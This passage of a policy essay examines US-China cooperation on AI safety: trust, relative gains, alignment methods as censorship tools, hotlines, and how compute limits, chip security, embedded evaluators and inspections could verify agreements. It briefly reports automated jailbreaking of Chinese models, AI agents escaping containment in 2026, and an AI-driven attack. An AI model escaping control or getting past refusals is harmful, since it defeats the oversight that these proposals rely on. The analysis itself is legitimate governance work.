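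On weapons, the two governments could build on their promise about nuclear launches. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to wide agreement in UN talks that people must keep control of autonomous weapons. But James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

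His objection applies most strongly to limits on self-improving AI. A government can promise to keep a person in charge of its missiles because it owns them. To limit self-improvement, it would have to know what its companies' unreleased models are doing, and China's filing rules do not cover unreleased models.

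## What are the objections to cooperation, and how good are the replies?

The objections to cooperation are strongest against a joint slowdown and against sharing methods for controlling a model's output. They are much weaker against incident alerts and closed test environments, which can work between governments that distrust each other. Chinese critics also object, and they are right that some proposed limits would keep China in second place.

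### Would China keep its word?

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in a 2020 speech that Washington must "distrust and verify" when it deals with the Chinese Communist Party. Critics of cooperation on AI fear that Chinese officials would keep talking while Chinese companies catch up, or make a promise and ignore it.

China's record gives some support for this. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun before the agreement. In late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Xi also said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea, and within three years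 it had put missiles on them.

China has kept its commitments better when outsiders could detect violations. In 2018, scientists found that someone was producing CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas that countries had agreed to phase out. They traced much of it to eastern China using air samples from Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Chinese critics have their own list of broken American promises. The US left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China had also signed, and has twice left the Paris climate agreement. In 1982 it said it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, but in December 2025 it approved a package worth about $11 billion. American officials reply that the 1982 promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. The chip rule of November 16, 2026, came three days before the Shenzhen summit and probably weakened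 Chinese trust further.

So neither country can be trusted to keep a promise that nobody can check. But China can use talks to buy time only if they make the US hold back, and an alert channel doesn't. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington's interest in safety doesn't require it to trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which also wouldn't depend on trust. Brakes are much harder to agree on than alerts, because each side needs to know that the other has stopped too.

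Talks can still waste time. The German Marshall Fund supports building new channels, but it says recent engagement has "yielded little other than frustration". If officials treat dialogue as a reason to put off safety rules at home, the talks could do harm even if China keeps every promise.

### Who would gain more?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain. An agreement that helps both countries could still weaken the US relative to China if it helps China more. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies similar reasoning to Amodei's proposal. He thinks that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model that everyone else builds on, and that a slowdown would hurt America's chances of doing either.

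The country that is behind often gains more from shared safety work, because it has more to learn. Suppose American AI systems cause five serious accidents a year and Chinese systems cause ten. Each accident hurts the country where it starts, and half of them hurt the other country too. A shared design for closed test environments then cuts the number that start in each country to four a year.

| | Accidents that hurt the US | Accidents that hurt China |
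| --- | --- | --- |
| Before sharing | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 |
| After sharing | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Reduction | 4 | 6.5 |

China gains more from sharing, but if the US refused to share, it would face four more accidents a year, three of them Chinese. China's larger gain would matter only if it gave China an advantage over the US, for example if having fewer accidents let Chinese companies build better models much faster. That is possible, since a company that trusts its test environment may run bolder experiments.

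Leavy's argument is much stronger against a slowdown by American companies alone than against a joint one. The effect of a joint slowdown is harder to judge because it depends on the kind of limit, and Beijing is most likely to accept the kinds that help China most.

### Safety research as a tool of repression

A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers in AI alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". Developers have known about this danger since at least 2022, when Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there was "very legitimate concern" about the use of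 their techniques for censorship.

Ball and Hackemann describe three points at which a developer can control a model:

- **Before training**, the developer can remove material from the data. This is expensive, because the model has to be trained again from scratch, but it goes deepest. A model that never read about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the facts later.
- **After the main training**, the developer can teach the model which answers to prefer and which requests to refuse. The Chinese internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.
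- **While people are using the model**, a separate filter can block an answer. Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write a reply critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal.

These controls can still be bypassed. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that a program that searched for effective wordings could get Chinese models to answer the great majority of the requests they had first refused in English. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to jailbreak. Research on resisting such jailbreaks would help block both criminals seeking weapons instructions and Chinese users seeking political information.

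Other safety research is of little use to a censor.

| Research | Use for safety | Use for repression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a model obey its operator | An agent stops when told to | An agent never refuses an order from the police |
| Teaching refusals and resisting jailbreaks | Criminals can't get weapons instructions | Citizens can't get banned history |
| Monitoring users | The developer notices someone planning a cyberattack | The state notices someone planning a protest |
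| Reading a model's internal activity | Researchers find hidden aims | Mixed: it can strengthen political controls or expose them |
| Closed test environments | An agent can't escape during a test | Very little |
| Tests for weapons knowledge | Developers learn what is too dangerous to release | Very little |

Research on a model's internal activity is a mixed case because it can work against the censor. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), researchers found a pattern linked to political sensitivity inside four models and removed it. Three then answered accurately on subjects they had been censoring. The fourth stopped refusing but got its facts wrong. A developer who can find such a pattern could presumably also strengthen it.

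The best reply to Ball and Hackemann's warning is that China already has most of these methods. Western researchers have published them, Chinese companies use them, and the state can also censor by banning foreign models. Ball and Hackemann themselves oppose stopping alignment research, because badly aligned systems could cause serious harm. They also point out that governments aren't the only danger, since Elon Musk has had his company's Grok model changed to fit his own political views.

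This reply justifies continuing the research better than it justifies doing it jointly. American scientists would have little to gain from helping a Chinese company improve its filters, and the company might use them mostly on political speech. Shared definitions of safety also need care. ChineseSafe, a set of 205,000 test items, treats political content as a category of safety, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). If the two governments agreed on a common safety test without listing the dangers it covered, Beijing could present its censorship as compliance. Joint work should therefore be limited to subjects such as containment, weapons knowledge and incident reports.

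### Human rights in safety talks

Cooperation can push human rights off the agenda. In February 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that pressing China on human rights could not interfere with work on the economy, climate change and security. Amnesty International said it was "shocked and extremely disappointed". In November 2021, a reporter asked John Kerry, the American climate envoy, about forced labour in Xinjiang, and he answered, "That's not my lane." Officials who run AI talks will be tempted to give the same answer. Hosting a friendly summit also makes a government look more respectable.

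American presidents faced the problem of cooperating with a repressive government throughout the Cold War. Richard Nixon signed the first limits on nuclear weapons in Moscow in 1972, while the Soviet authorities were locking dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. The agreements did not help the dissidents, but they were worth having because a nuclear war would have killed dissidents too.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 combined cooperation on security with commitments on human rights. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it signed a text that also promised respect for human rights. The exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called the agreement a betrayal of Eastern Europe, and for some years he seemed to be right. In 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government kept its promises, and a court later sentenced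 him to seven years in a labour camp. But similar groups formed across the Soviet bloc, and Western governments raised their cases at follow-up meetings. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that this helped bring down communist rule. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force probably mattered more.

The Helsinki Accords show that a government can negotiate with a repressive state and still press it on human rights. But they are a poor model for the current AI talks, because Beijing is not asking for anything like the recognition of borders that Moscow sought at Helsinki, and the published agreements contain nothing that a Uyghur activist could cite. China also imprisons people who try to use such promises. Liu Xiaobo received an 11-year sentence in 2009, largely for helping to write Charter 08, a call for democracy modelled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77,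 which had cited Helsinki.

Making human rights a condition of the safety talks would probably fail. In the 1970s, Congress tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to freer emigration. Moscow rejected the terms, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. If Washington refused to exchange AI alerts until China closed its surveillance platforms, it would most likely get neither the alerts nor the closures.

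A better approach is to keep the subjects separate and refuse to trade one for the other. This worked in December 2021, when Congress passed its ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang the month after Kerry announced a climate declaration with China. Governments can also choose their partners carefully. An exchange on test environments needs engineers from Moonshot or a university, not the Ministry of Public Security or a company that sells face recognition to the Xinjiang police. Governments will probably still apply somewhat less pressure, because officials who want a meeting to go well have a reason not to mention the camps.

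### Would Beijing ask for chips?

Beijing could offer safety promises in return for looser chip controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, supports the talks but says chip access "shouldn't be bartered for promises" about dangers that cross borders. The risk is real because trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, and China complained about American restrictions at the first AI talks in 2024.

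So far, safety talks and export controls have remained separate. The US kept export controls out of the September session in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington can also refuse to loosen the controls. When it did loosen them, by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, it got a 25% tariff but no safety promise.

Trading chips for promises would be a bad deal because China could quickly drop its promises after the US had delivered chips it couldn't take back. A trade that required China to act first, such as by letting inspectors into a data centre, would be easier to defend. Beijing may also value chips less as a concession than Americans assume, since it has itself been restricting imports of the H200.

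Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the US should threaten to sharply restrict trade unless China agrees to slow AI development jointly. The threat might get China to negotiate, but China could also respond with new limits on rare earths, and the threat would confirm Chinese suspicion that safety is a form of pressure.

### Unanswered hotlines

Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline to Beijing had rung "in an empty room" the few times Americans had used it. The record is poor:

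- In May 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US called it an accident. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and it took President Clinton about a week to get Jiang Zemin on the phone.
- In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, the US embassy in Beijing spent hours trying to reach someone who would answer.
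- In February 2023, the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, and China's defence minister refused it.

There are exceptions. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him no attack was coming. Milley called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol.

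The difference may be that Milley and Li had nothing to blame each other for. In 1999 and 2023, China was angry at the US and refused to talk partly to show it. Chinese officials also tend to wait for the leadership to settle on a position before talking. Some Chinese strategists dislike crisis hotlines in principle, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver. They think the US would sail closer to China's coast if it thought a phone call could fix any accident.

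Unlike a hotline call, an AI alert can be useful even if nobody replies. If Washington sends the address of a runaway agent's servers and instructions for blocking it, Chinese engineers can act on the message even while their leaders refuse to take calls. The channel would be less reliable for convincing Beijing that an attack was an accident, because that requires someone senior to listen. Testing the channel regularly and using it for minor incidents would help, because officials who already exchange messages every month don't need a political decision to open the next one.

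### Is safety a pretext for containment?

Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that AI safety could become another way to contain China's technology. In July, Xi called for human control of AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". According to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, said American calls for a slowdown really showed a wish to preserve the American lead and remove obstacles to global expansion.

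Much of this is accurate. American officials have repeatedly cited national security to restrict Chinese companies, and Amodei openly wants to slow China down. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. It also affects Chinese users, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, ABC News reports.

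The suspicion exists inside Chinese companies too. In September, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote in a widely read blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He feared a future in which a few companies held most of the resources and everyone else had only weak AI. His fear resembles Amodei's fear of the Chinese state, except that it is about companies. Liu proposes open models, which would spread the power more widely but would also give it to criminals.

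The main reply is that the danger can be real even if Americans also cite it for their own purposes. Most of the known escapes in 2026 involved American models, and Chinese authorities have reached similar conclusions about the risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on November 16, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The article's writers were clearly not trying to contain China, though they did not call for a slowdown, and the article may not signal a change in policy.

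Beijing objects mostly to the terms of cooperation. It wants an equal say in setting AI standards, according to Lim (2026) in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Experts quoted by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* argue that winning the AI race would not protect any country from AI's risks. Washington could best answer Beijing's objection by accepting rules that burden American companies. On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he did not say what they were. They would be a start if they applied equally to OpenAI and Moonshot.

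### Would limits freeze the American lead?

The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies are calling for a slowdown because their lead is getting harder to keep. He predicted that none of them would really slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back.

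Whether a limit freezes the lead depends on its design. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 85. If both countries agree to improve by no more than five points a year, the scores after two years are 110 and 95, and China is still 15 points behind. If they agree instead that nobody may go above 110 until scientists know how to make more capable models safe, American companies reach the ceiling first and have to wait there while Chinese companies catch up.

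Ma's objection therefore applies to limits on pace but not to ceilings. Salib, an American, accepts the point about pace and says China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently second. But a ceiling gives up the American lead, which Leavy and Trump want to keep, so a limit that satisfies critics in one country will usually offend critics in the other.

China's nuclear history suggests how this could change. In 1963, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. China, which had no bomb yet, called the treaty a fraud meant to protect their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after finishing its last series of tests. China may likewise become more willing to accept limits on AI as its models get closer to the American ones, while the US becomes less willing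 to offer them.

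## Could either side check that the other keeps an agreement?

The US and China could each probably find a very large secret data centre in the other country, but neither could yet prove what the chips inside were doing. An agreement to report incidents can work with little checking. Checking an agreement on testing requires people with access to the models, and checking a limit on training requires equipment that nobody has finished building. Developers can now train very capable models with less computing power, which makes a limit on training easier to break in secret.

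Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether governments sign any agreement at all may depend on these checks. Their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal check as one that shows a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. In practice, the methods that show the most about a model usually expose the most secrets.

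### What would each agreement require?

| Agreement | What a checker has to find out | An easy way to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report serious incidents | Whether the other side has kept an incident quiet | Say nothing about failures that no outsider noticed |
| Test models before release | Whether the developer tested the model it released and reported the true results | Test a weaker version, or use the dangerous model only in-house |
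| Limit the training of new models | Whether anyone in the country has trained a model above the limit | Train it in a secret data centre, or disguise the work |

Each country could partly check the other's incident reports, because victims notice attacks. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's network and no warning came through the alert channel, Washington would know that Beijing had either missed the incident or hidden it. But failures inside a company's own network could stay secret for years. The other country would then miss a useful lesson, but it would not fall behind in the AI race.

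The US can already check some of what Chinese developers say about their tests by downloading their open-weight models and testing them itself, as CAISI does. China cannot do the same with closed American models. A rule about releases would also miss models that companies use only in-house. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and the newest was well ahead of its best public model.

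Testing the finished model may come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion, since it hopes to supply evaluators who work inside companies, but the attack did happen before any release.

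A limit on training is the hardest to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four parts. The checker has to confirm that:

- companies really did the computing work they declared
- that work followed the rules
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden data centres

A country needs only one gap in verification to cheat, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if the country can hide another one.

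### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose the two countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. The run therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip

Finishing in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 43 to 58 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes.

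A site of that size needs a large building, cooling equipment and a strong connection to the power grid, all of which are hard to hide. But a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one used to train a banned model. So a cheater might do better to misuse a known data centre than to build a secret one.

### From sales records to whistleblowers

The table combines Baker and colleagues' judgements with what companies have tried since. Most of the methods would work better together than alone.

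| Method | What it detects | Secrets it exposes | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts and sales records | How many chips a company or country has | Customers and stocks | Partly ready, but smuggled chips are missing |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Few | Ready, but easy to evade |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Layout and security of the site | Practised in nuclear arms control, untried for AI |
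| Security features on chips | What each chip ran | Potentially the model itself, unless well protected | Not secure enough |
| Network and power sensors | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Data passing between chips | Still in development |
| Evaluators inside companies | Unsafe practices and broken promises, even before release | Research methods and unreleased models | Started in the US in 2026 |
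| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on what they may discuss | Ready, but unreliable |

Inspectors could start counting chips at the factory, then follow a random sample of new chips from manufacture to destruction and check that each one was where its owner said. Chips already in use are harder to trace. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling is right, China has enough smuggled Nvidia chips to run more than 25 of the example's training runs at once. Washington would also need honest production figures from Huawei.

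Satellites, including those with infrared cameras, can help find sites that the chip records missed. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement, because a government could put a data centre underground or spread the training over many smaller sites. Inspectors could then visit suspicious buildings. They could also visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at some facilities. Counting the chips at a site would not show inspectors what the chips had been used for.

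Security features on AI chips could let each side check that the other keeps an agreement. A chip can be designed to start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Another feature, confidential computing, is meant to let a tester question a model without being able to copy it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

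But people keep breaking such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security device that had a high security certificate. China would also have to trust chips that Americans designed, or the US would have to trust Huawei's. If the existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate sensors avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing data centres. If a company declares work that should keep its chips busy half the time, but power meters show them running at full speed all day, the company has to explain the extra use. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on their own computers and check whether the results match.

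Sensors are imprecise, though, and a small violation could fall within the margin of error. Precise checks might need a device for every chip, which could mean millions of devices. Each government would also fear that the other had hidden spying equipment in them. The two sides could agree on a simple public design and take apart randomly chosen devices to check them, but Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no research.

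Whistleblowers could reveal cheating without any new technology, and a large project has many people who could report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could offer rewards and meet regularly with staff. But a government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and AI is likely to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

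The two countries will spy on each other with or without an agreement, and that spying helps reveal violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei says the key step in making promises about the pace of AI verifiable is to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, so they could notice a dangerous model long before its release.

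Anthropic began the experiment in autumn 2026. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can make it remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

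OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes writing embedded evaluators into federal law, which could give them real authority.

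American evaluators such as METR would not convince Beijing. If an American critic doubts METR's independence from Anthropic, Chinese officials have even more reason to doubt it, and Washington would hardly trust evaluators who answered to the Chinese state. Teams that included people from other countries might be more credible, but they would also see more secrets than almost any other kind of inspector.

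### What if frontier models need less computing?

In December 2026 a disclosure by Anthropic weakened the case for limits based on computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, sometimes far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and the limit in the earlier example would not have stopped them.

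Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would cover more models but also make cheating easier to hide. A training run of that size needs only about 2,900 chips for 100 days and draws four to six megawatts, so it could fit inside an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would have to monitor many more companies and buildings.

Anthropic has nevertheless supported a threshold of 10²⁵ for large American developers since June. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may still need more computing power to get the same result.

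In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods are three times as efficient, matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations.

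If Nesov is right, a limit of 10²⁶ could still catch the most dangerous models for now, but it would catch fewer of them as training methods improved. Baker and colleagues had already warned that no fixed limit could work forever. They suggest using the time a limit provides to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Satellite images, power data and chip counts lose the most usefulness as training runs get smaller, because they are best at finding big projects. Sensors could in principle detect a smaller run, but only with more precision and wider coverage. Evaluators and whistleblowers are affected least, since a person who knows about a secret project can report it whether it uses 3,000 chips or 30,000. Tests of a finished model also work regardless of how much it cost to train.

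Governments could instead limit the total computing that a company uses for research to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and cap this research at 15% of it, while auditors check the logs. They estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. A secret cluster of 2,900 chips could break a limit on single training runs, but it would add little to the total research of a company with a million chips.

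Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version of their audit is too easy to cheat, though they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. The auditors would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and some research does both.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. This would count improvements in efficiency as well as in computing power. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that the measure leaves out the later stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover 2026) argues that developers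 could also game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would presumably predict ordinary text badly even if it were very capable. Checking the measure also requires access to unreleased models, so it would still depend on evaluators inside the companies.

### Would either country let inspectors in?

Inspection is harder in a closed political system, mainly because there are fewer unofficial ways to find out what is happening. American newspapers report disputes over new data centres, and lawsuits make company documents public. Chinese journalists have much less freedom to investigate a secret state project. China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of data related to national security, so an engineer who spoke to a foreign inspector could face prison. Beijing could promise to protect whistleblowers, but they might not believe it.

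Inspections would also reveal different things about the two countries. Washington would probably learn a lot about where China's chips are, while Beijing can learn much of this about the US from public sources. But American companies would have more to lose than Chinese ones from inspections of their research, because American models are ahead.

A closed state can come to accept foreign inspection, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual inspection flights as a plan for spying. In 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

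In 1987, the US demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site at short notice. When the Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspections, the US reduced its demand, partly because intelligence agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors in American facilities.

AI companies have similar worries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company keeps some information about its computing and training from the public because competitors or criminals could use it. Chinese inspectors would be much less welcome than METR, especially while Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying American models. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work that they would not want foreign officials to see. Chinese companies that work with China's military have the same reason to refuse inspections.

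Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the conflict. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers in a test room, while the inspected country would control every connection out of it. The developer would load its model, and the only information to leave the room would be whether the model had passed. Engineers have yet to show that such a room would be secure against two rival intelligence services. They could practise with a published open-weight model, because a leak would reveal no secrets.
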